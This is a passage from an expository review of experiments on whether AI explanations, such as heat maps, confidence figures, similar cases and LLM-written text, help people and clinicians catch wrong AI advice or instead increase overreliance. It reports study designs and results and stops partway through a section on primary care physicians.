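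The book reviews were an exception, because there the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy for people to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the AI less. In one comparison on the reviews, highlights chosen by a person worked no better than those generated by software, so poor explanations don't seem to account for the overall result.

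In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a modern language model. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had judged each price from the car's photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined judgement, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw the two separate judgements, and half saw written explanations.

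| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Photos and specifications agree, separate judgements hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| … separate judgements shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Photos and specifications disagree, separate judgements hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| … separate judgements shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

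Written explanations raised overall accuracy by about three points, almost entirely because people accepted more correct advice. People also overrode wrong advice slightly less often. That drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that explanations helped people catch mistakes.

Showing participants that the photo-based and specification-based judgements matched did more harm, as they then overrode only a quarter of the wrong advice. A match didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. Both judgements also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Showing participants that the judgements disagreed might have warned them, but it made no difference. The study included only eight wrongly judged cars of each kind, so the exact size of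 the effect is uncertain.

People also rejected advice they should have accepted. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even the group with the fullest display scored only 66.9%, but would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

### Reading the explanation instead of checking

People may miss mistakes because they read the explanation when they would otherwise have looked at the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. A program suggested six changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Participants accepted or declined each change, once with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing",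 and once without.

The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% without explanations to 23.7% with them, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Acceptance hardly changed, at 4.50 of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced checking and served mainly as reassurance. Of 49 interview comments about the explanations, 32 were positive and four were negative.

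The eye tracking is suggestive, but extra text takes up some share of viewing time even if people check as carefully as before. Average time spent on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but this difference wasn't reliable in such a small group. The study also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether less attention to the plan led to more mistakes.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half the verdicts were wrong, and participants could click to open two source documents for each claim. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with only 55% to 57% of those given one. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong verdicts: 35.5% of the time without explanations,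 39.5% when the explanation justified the verdict, and 32.1% when it described the AI's uncertainty.

So people can check less without making noticeably more mistakes. This may depend on what the explanations contain. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' study quoted or summarised the documents, so a reader could take in some of the evidence without opening them. An explanation such as "Reduction of overstaffing" gives a planner no such information about the shift plan.

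### The average effect

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating analysis in which AI agents find and code new experiments, estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.52. People often do better with the AI's help than without it but still worse than the AI alone, so the shortfall doesn't mean that advice makes people worse.

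*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between fixed answers. People given explained advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help (4,589 participants, interval 0.28 to 0.76). Their advantage over people who saw the advice alone, which isolates the effect of the explanation, was only 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants, interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, one standard deviation between participants was 11.5 percentage points of accuracy. On that scale, explained advice would add about six points, about one of them from the explanation.

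Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers hadn't described how they assigned people to groups or had dropped participants afterwards.

| Explained advice compared with advice alone | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
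| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals (what would change the output) | −0.02 |

The effect differed significantly with the studies' risk of bias. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance, so these results give little reason to prefer one type. A few unusual results caused most of the variation between experiments, and removing them left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10.

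Haag's analysis covers only accuracy, so it can't separate better judgement from greater acceptance of advice. When advice is usually right, an explanation that only persuades people to follow it will also raise accuracy, and this may account for some of the 0.09 effect.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

These results may arise because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, the content hardly matters, and acceptance of right and wrong advice should rise by the same amount. Mishra and colleagues' results come close to this. Between the barest display and the fullest, acceptance of right advice rose by 9.6 points and overriding of wrong advice fell by 8.4 points.

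But some explanations do reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation, which highlighted the AI's supposed route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

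Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions as the mazes got harder. The highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so a highlighted route saves little effort, whereas in a large maze following a route is much quicker than finding one.

Presenting the same information as a hard-to-read list of directions ("left, up, right, up…") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, but only 15 people saw this version.

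People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. By a rough calculation, if one suggestion in five is wrong and checking always reveals the right exit, each check earns an extra 10 cents on average at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one, which is too little for most people to search a large maze.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Most explanations in this research don't make the answer quick to check. A list of influential words or measurements describes how the model reached its answer, but the reader still has to work out whether the answer is right.

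Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification:

- In the five where it did, people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone.
- In 21 of the 24 where it didn't, they failed to do so.
- In the other three, which include two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the combination did beat both, but it also did so with advice and confidence figures alone.

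The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. The classification isn't always obvious, and they themselves describe verification as a matter of degree.

The maze results also show that being able to verify an answer isn't enough to reduce overreliance. The highlighted route made verification possible in medium mazes too, yet overreliance there didn't fall. Pay changed behaviour even though the explanations stayed the same. Whether checking is worth the effort explains both results better than whether it is possible. But many explanations fail regardless of effort or pay because they don't allow verification. A list of influential words, for example, can't prove that a review is positive, however carefully someone reads it. Together, the two accounts imply that an explanation helps when it makes a real check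 easy enough to be worth doing. When it doesn't, people may still take it as a sign of competence and be persuaded by it without checking the answer.

Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions about single cases. This seems too strong. A faithful explanation can't verify a diagnosis, but it can still be useful, as with the sepsis alert that rested on an antibiotic order. Fok and Weld also allow that an explanation may expose reasoning so odd that the user rightly ignores the advice. Still, most lists of top reasons help a nurse much less than a highlighted route helps someone solving a maze, because she can confirm that the patient's pulse is 120 and still not know whether the patient has sepsis.

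### Making people think before they see advice

If people skip checking advice because it takes effort, a designer can make skipping harder. Cognitive forcing does this, for example, by making people commit to an answer before they see the advice or wait before it appears. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations.

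Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the measures also made people reject more right advice. This matters more the better the AI is. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a one-point drop in how often people accept right advice cancels out a three-point rise in how often they override wrong advice. If it is right 90% of the time, the same drop cancels out a nine-point rise. Participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might well reject the version that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, although these people may need it least.

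The timing of the pause probably matters. Mishra and colleagues made everyone look at each car for at least 20 seconds, but the advice was already on the screen, and visible agreement still persuaded people. In one of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people gave their own estimates before learning there was a model, and seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse at correcting its large mistakes.

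### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes a more radical change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it. He would have them give evidence for and against several possible answers and let the person choose. A doctor who suspected one disease could ask what supports that diagnosis, what counts against it, and how the alternatives compare.

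*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for photographs of skin lesions. It shows which visual features count for and against each of several diagnoses, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | diagnosis is right) / P(feature | diagnosis is wrong) ]

A feature has a positive weight for melanoma if it is three times as common with melanoma as without it, and a weight of zero if it is equally common either way.

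This approach gives people no single answer to accept, and it resembles how doctors already compare diagnoses. But people still have to read the evidence. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested the idea and found no improvement in decisions, because participants engaged only superficially with the arguments for and against. Bansal and colleagues tried a simpler version in which the display highlighted words supporting each of the two possible answers. In a pilot, this reduced the influence of wrong recommendations, but in the main study it didn't improve overall accuracy, and participants were especially unlikely to rate these explanations as useful.

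Supporters of the approach acknowledge that the extra effort is a drawback. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation and that the approach suits important decisions where there is time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made in large numbers. Sepsis alerts are an awkward case because they involve important decisions that nurses and doctors have to make quickly and often.

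### Showing confidence

A confidence figure takes less effort to read than a list of arguments, and it can vary with the risk of a mistake in each case. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the AI's advice with a confidence figure but no explanation did better than the AI alone on all three tasks. But no group saw the advice without the figure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the figure.

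Their data also show how limited a confidence score can be. The AI made eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, seven of them in the half where it was less confident. A person who rejected all the advice in that half would have avoided those seven mistakes but lost 18 correct answers. The scores were this informative only because the researchers had first corrected the model's raw scores, which were unreliable.

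People may also misread the display. Rollwagen and colleagues showed hospital staff forecasts of care demand as a line inside a shaded band, where a wider band meant more uncertainty. When asked for the most uncertain day, participants often picked the day when the band was highest. They scored between 0.28 and 0.50 out of 1 on such questions, compared with 0.94 when identifying days that needed action. A note explaining the band didn't solve the problem. The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, and one participant asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty.

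Even people who understand a confidence figure can be misled if it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still followed 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts but only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Before displaying confidence figures, a hospital therefore has to check, using data from its own patients, that high-confidence advice is right more often than low-confidence advice.

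## Experiments with clinicians shown scores, heat maps and similar cases

The people who priced apartments and used cars in these experiments had little expertise with which to judge the advice. Clinicians have years of training and might notice a wrong suggestion that a layperson would miss. To test this, researchers give clinicians medical cases with advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and sometimes add an explanation. The best-known of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and in many of them the advice came from an image classifier or was made up by the researchers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended this earlier work.

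### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps decide what should happen next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The group sizes below come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

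| Radiologists | Number | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, but afterwards it was wrong 30% of the time. A system with that error rate would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so a radiologist who had checked the first ten and agreed with them had good reason to expect better advice than she got. New software may gain credibility in a similar way if its first weeks on a ward happen to go well.

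The drop in the table is larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of right ones. Readers saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have graded the same images alone. If inexperienced readers would have been right 60% of the time, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The interface also had a heat map that could be turned off, but the reported comparison between right and wrong suggestions doesn't show whether the map made any difference.

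In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI marks. Some of the marks were false alarms. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers gave it 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times either way.

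Experience seems to have protected readers from false alarms about aneurysms better than from wrong mammogram grades. This may be because an aneurysm mark points to a particular vessel, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, whereas a grade is a judgement about the whole mammogram. But both studies had very few experienced readers, so the difference could also be due to chance.

A wrong all-clear may be harder to catch than a false alarm because it gives the reader nothing to inspect. A more recent mammography study tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly cleared the images, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Readers were also less likely to look at the cancers, and looked at them for less time. Unlike in the nurse-scheduling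 study, there is evidence here that less looking went with more mistakes.

Bad advice can also mislead doctors when they believe it comes from a person. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians received chest X-rays with advice that human experts had written, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses significantly worse whatever the label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but its mistakes still affected their diagnoses. "Automation bias" may therefore be too narrow a name for doctors' tendency to follow bad advice from a computer.

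### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Wrong advice would matter less over time if clinicians learned from their patients' outcomes when to stop following it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do, under unusually favourable conditions, since participants learned each patient's outcome immediately. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

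The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Although their second rating was accurate, they left about 13 of the 30 patients in that group untreated, which meant six or seven fewer recoveries per physician.

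In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless (70% of patients recovered with or without it), so the right rating was zero. Physicians gave it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

One reason may be that the label influenced what the physicians saw. Finding out whether a drug works requires comparing treated with untreated patients, and in the first experiment physicians left an average of only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, they treated an average of about 11 of the patients labelled barely sensitive and left 19 untreated, so they could make a fair comparison, and they still thought the drug worked moderately well.

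Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor who knows nothing about a disease could sensibly defer to the label, since medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. This could justify the treatment decisions but hardly the ratings, because a doctor can follow a protocol and still notice that it isn't working. The experiments had no group without labels, and people tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. So the labels explain the gap between the two ratings, but not necessarily why both were so far above zero.

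Hospital patients also vary more than the invented ones, and feedback on them is slower, so clinicians are unlikely to discover a faulty model from experience alone.

### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

An explanation might expose a faulty model when experience doesn't. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause, and a patient could have more than one.

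Participants saw the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The next six cases included a model's predictions, and a random half of the participants also saw heat maps. The predictions came from an ordinary model for three of these six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
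|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, predictions only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model, predictions and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, predictions and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the model's heat map for a patient without pneumonia. The map highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

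Jabbour and colleagues had made the clue obvious on purpose. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that they had expected participants to notice the model was faulty and stop relying on it. With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

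Similar maps had helped developers find the shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors, but those developers were looking for faults, and many of the clinicians didn't know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the clinicians were unaware that a model could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't know this may take a highlighted collarbone for a flaw in the picture, or for something the model can detect and she can't.

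Whether such a system would help or harm overall depends on how often it is wrong. On the averages above, clinicians with heat maps would do better than their baseline if biased predictions made up less than about a third of cases, because a gain of 4.4 points on each of two cases roughly balances a loss of 9.1 points on one. Without heat maps, the limit is about a fifth. These calculations assume that clinicians would respond the same way if biased predictions were rarer.

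Another approach is to hide predictions that are likely to mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for similar patients. On the conditions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the predictions. In a third arrangement, clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them instead of these predictions.

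This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians left conditions untreated more often than they did without AI. The effect was clearest among those who hadn't used AI in their practice. They may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though every participant in that group had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would presumably hide some good predictions and show some bad ones.

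### Marks on the image or a similar case

A prototype-based explanation shows a typical image of the suggested diagnosis for the reader to compare with the patient's image. A 2022 online experiment compared this format with boxes drawn around the relevant part of the patient's image. The 220 participants were US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and each read eight chest X-rays. They opened each X-ray before seeing a diagnosis with either a box or a typical image. Six of the eight diagnoses were right.

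When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown similar cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Whether the advice was right mattered far more than how it was explained. For one X-ray of a collapsed lung, 97% of physicians made the correct diagnosis when the advice was correct, but only 26% did when the advice was pneumonia.

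The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice, dividing their degree of agreement by the seconds they spent considering it. Fast agreement scored high, fast rejection scored strongly negative, and slow decisions of either kind scored near zero. They called this measure "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Boxes produced higher scores than similar cases did, whether the advice was right or wrong.

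Despite its name, the score measures reliance, not trust. Physicians may also have agreed quickly because the boxes showed them where to look, which let them check the advice quickly. If that were the main reason, boxes should also have helped them reject wrong advice, but there was no sign of this. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in the diagnosis didn't differ reliably between formats, so these self-reports alone would not have revealed the effect.

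No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the similar cases by hand, and both were probably better than software would produce. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared advice with and without marks on the image. Accuracy was highest when the advice was marked on the image and labelled as coming from AI, and physicians who weren't radiologists benefited most. But all the advice was correct, so the gain may only mean that physicians accepted more of it.

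### Text against heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with short written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, and an AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia. Equal numbers of suggestions came with text, a heat map, both or neither. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

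Accuracy across all the cases was about the same with the four formats. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text alone also made participants more likely to accept the AI's suggestions in general. They accepted 67.3% of them, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other formats.

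Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was clinically true. This is different from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe a shadow on the lung accurately whether or not the model used it. It can also be true when the diagnosis is wrong, since the same shadow may have another cause. The ratings lead to four situations:

| | Explanation mostly true | Explanation mostly false |
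|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Convincing: supports a right answer | Confusing: casts doubt on a right answer |
| AI is wrong | Misleading: supports a wrong answer | Revealing: exposes a wrong answer |

When the AI was wrong but the text was mostly true, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. In the convincing and revealing situations, where the explanation was as good or as bad as the advice, text combined with a heat map worked best, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 7.1 points over text alone.

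So a more accurate explanation of the X-ray is not always better for the person reading it. If a developer improves the explanations but not the diagnoses, some explanations that would have revealed a wrong diagnosis could mislead the reader instead. Developers also can't show only explanations that are as accurate as the advice, because they would need to know which advice is wrong.

Participants did not prefer the format that helped them most. On average, they ranked text first, the combination second, no explanation third and heat maps last. They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate when it showed heat maps than when it showed text, although all four conditions used the same image classifier. The text came from a model trained on radiologists' reports and sounded like a colleague's notes, which may be why participants were slower to doubt it. A heat map that highlights the wrong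 organ is easier to dismiss, although Jabbour and colleagues' participants often didn't dismiss such maps.

### Opposite responses behind one average

In several studies, most of the improvement comes from the prediction, and the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

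Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found the same pattern at Oxford in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), and also published each participant's results. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They looked at 65 images on three occasions at least a day apart, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the current one, with the matching areas highlighted.

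The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 with explanations. The second drop could easily be chance. But six participants had improved by between 0.2 and 7.1 days at the last stage, and four had got worse by between 0.4 and 4.6. These changes largely cancelled out in the average. Four of the participants show how differently people responded:

| Change in error with explanations | Agreement with the model, before and after | What the participant said about the explanations |
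|---|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | 49% to 98% | They improved trust and understanding |
| 7.1 days better | 29% to 37% | They showed where to look but were sometimes "completely off" |
| 0.4 days worse | 100% to 100% | Proof that the model is accurate would be enough |
| 4.4 days worse | 97% to 69% | They caused a loss of interest in the model's opinion |

The model's average error was 9.4 days, far lower than the participants' error when they worked alone, so anyone who moved closer to its estimates would usually improve, whatever the reason. The first participant in the table may have learned to judge the model better, or may just have been persuaded to follow it. The last one found the explanations off-putting, stopped looking at the estimates and so lost the benefit of a good model. If the model had been bad, following its estimates would have done harm and ignoring them would have helped.

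Participants who said the explanations were helpful tended to have improved (correlation of 0.74). A hospital couldn't use this to decide in advance who should see explanations, because participants were asked after the last stage. Age, clinical experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit, though with ten people only a very strong relationship would have been detectable.

Some of the variation must also be noise, since each person went through each stage only once. The explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the improvement too. If the ten individual changes are treated as a sample, the 95% interval for the average effect runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study is good evidence that an average can hide large differences between people, but it is weak evidence about which clinicians benefit from explanations.

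Averages can also hide differences between groups. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians read case histories in which software had underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, not a significant difference. But when the software was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right two-thirds of the time, while trainees were never right. Only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so these rates could be very different in a larger study.

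In the experiment comparing boxes with similar cases, the effect of expertise depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, boxes helped more than similar cases only at high stated confidence for non-radiologists and only at low stated confidence for radiologists. A single figure for both groups combined would have hidden this difference.

### Vignettes, error rates and sample sizes

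These experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would knowingly accept. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the total in the main part of the mammography experiment and in Kayser and colleagues' study, and half of the AI cases in Jabbour and colleagues' study used biased models. Researchers need many errors because each participant sees only a few cases. If one suggestion in 50 were wrong, a radiologist reading 50 mammograms would see only one error.

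The high error rate exaggerates the total harm from wrong advice, but it may understate the harm from each mistake. Clinicians who see several bad suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, whereas those who have seen hundreds of good ones may stop checking. An experiment with a fixed error rate can't show either effect.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. This result is compatible with the mammography experiment, because radiologists can follow many of an AI's mistakes and still find more cancers with its help if the mistakes are rare enough. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing, and concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

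A written case, or vignette, also leaves out much of what protects patients. The clinician can't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and a wrong answer hurts nobody. Participants in the 2022 X-ray experiment received a $10 gift card and spent about 20 seconds on each piece of advice. Kayser and colleagues offered double pay to the top 20%, which should have encouraged more care but is still a much weaker incentive than a patient's safety. But nobody interrupted the participants or gave them 15 other patients to look after, so it is hard to say whether clinicians would check advice more or less carefully on a ward.

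Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head, but Nicolson and colleagues asked them to do it by eye. As a result, the sonographers may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work, or benefited less from explanations based on visual similarity.

Most studies are also too small to detect these effects. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. More than 80% used post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence in the diagnosis, but they often increased mental effort too.

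Even with 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could measure the benefit of adding heat maps to biased models only to within about five points either way. With 25 clinicians and the same design, the margin would be about 21 points, which is larger than the harm the biased models did. A study that small would probably fail to detect the benefit of a useful explanation, and if it did find a significant benefit, the estimate would probably be far too large.

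Small studies also often fail to compare a model's predictions with and without explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to treatment, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP values. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%, but they might have done just as well with the model's predictions alone.

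## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Heat maps take some practice to interpret, whereas anyone can follow a sentence such as "the border is irregular", but that sentence may still be hard to judge. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment ranked text as their favourite format, yet when the AI was wrong they were less accurate with text alone than with heat maps. Language models write more fluently than the system used in that experiment, and developers can control their tone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers made a model's explanations neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive just by changing the prompt. How convincing an explanation sounds may therefore be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

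Three studies published in 2026 tested explanations of this kind on physicians, and their results conflict.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, reports two experiments. In the first, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier suggested an answer for each photograph and was right on ten and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the prediction with only a confidence figure, or with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or written reasons.

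A classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons for it. GPT-4V received the classifier's answer in its prompt, along with a request for the visual evidence behind it. Its text therefore couldn't reveal how the classifier had reached its answer, and it supported wrong diagnoses as readily as right ones.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, all cases | AI right | AI wrong |
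|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| … with a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| … with similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| … with written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Both effects were about one and a half times as large as with the prediction alone, which suggests that the text mainly made people follow the advice more. On these figures, the AI would have to be right at least 61% of the time to help people who saw written reasons, and 63% of the time to help those who saw only the prediction. The text therefore made little difference to how accurate an AI must be to help. The extra loss from text when the AI was wrong was statistically significant compared with the prediction alone, but the overall advantage of text was not.

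Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text explanations led to accuracy 11.7 points higher than heat maps did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

GPT-4V's explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can be asymmetrical too. A lay person could confirm from the photograph that the description was accurate and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

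### Primary care physicians

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The main test cases were four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The advice was correct about 80% of the time.

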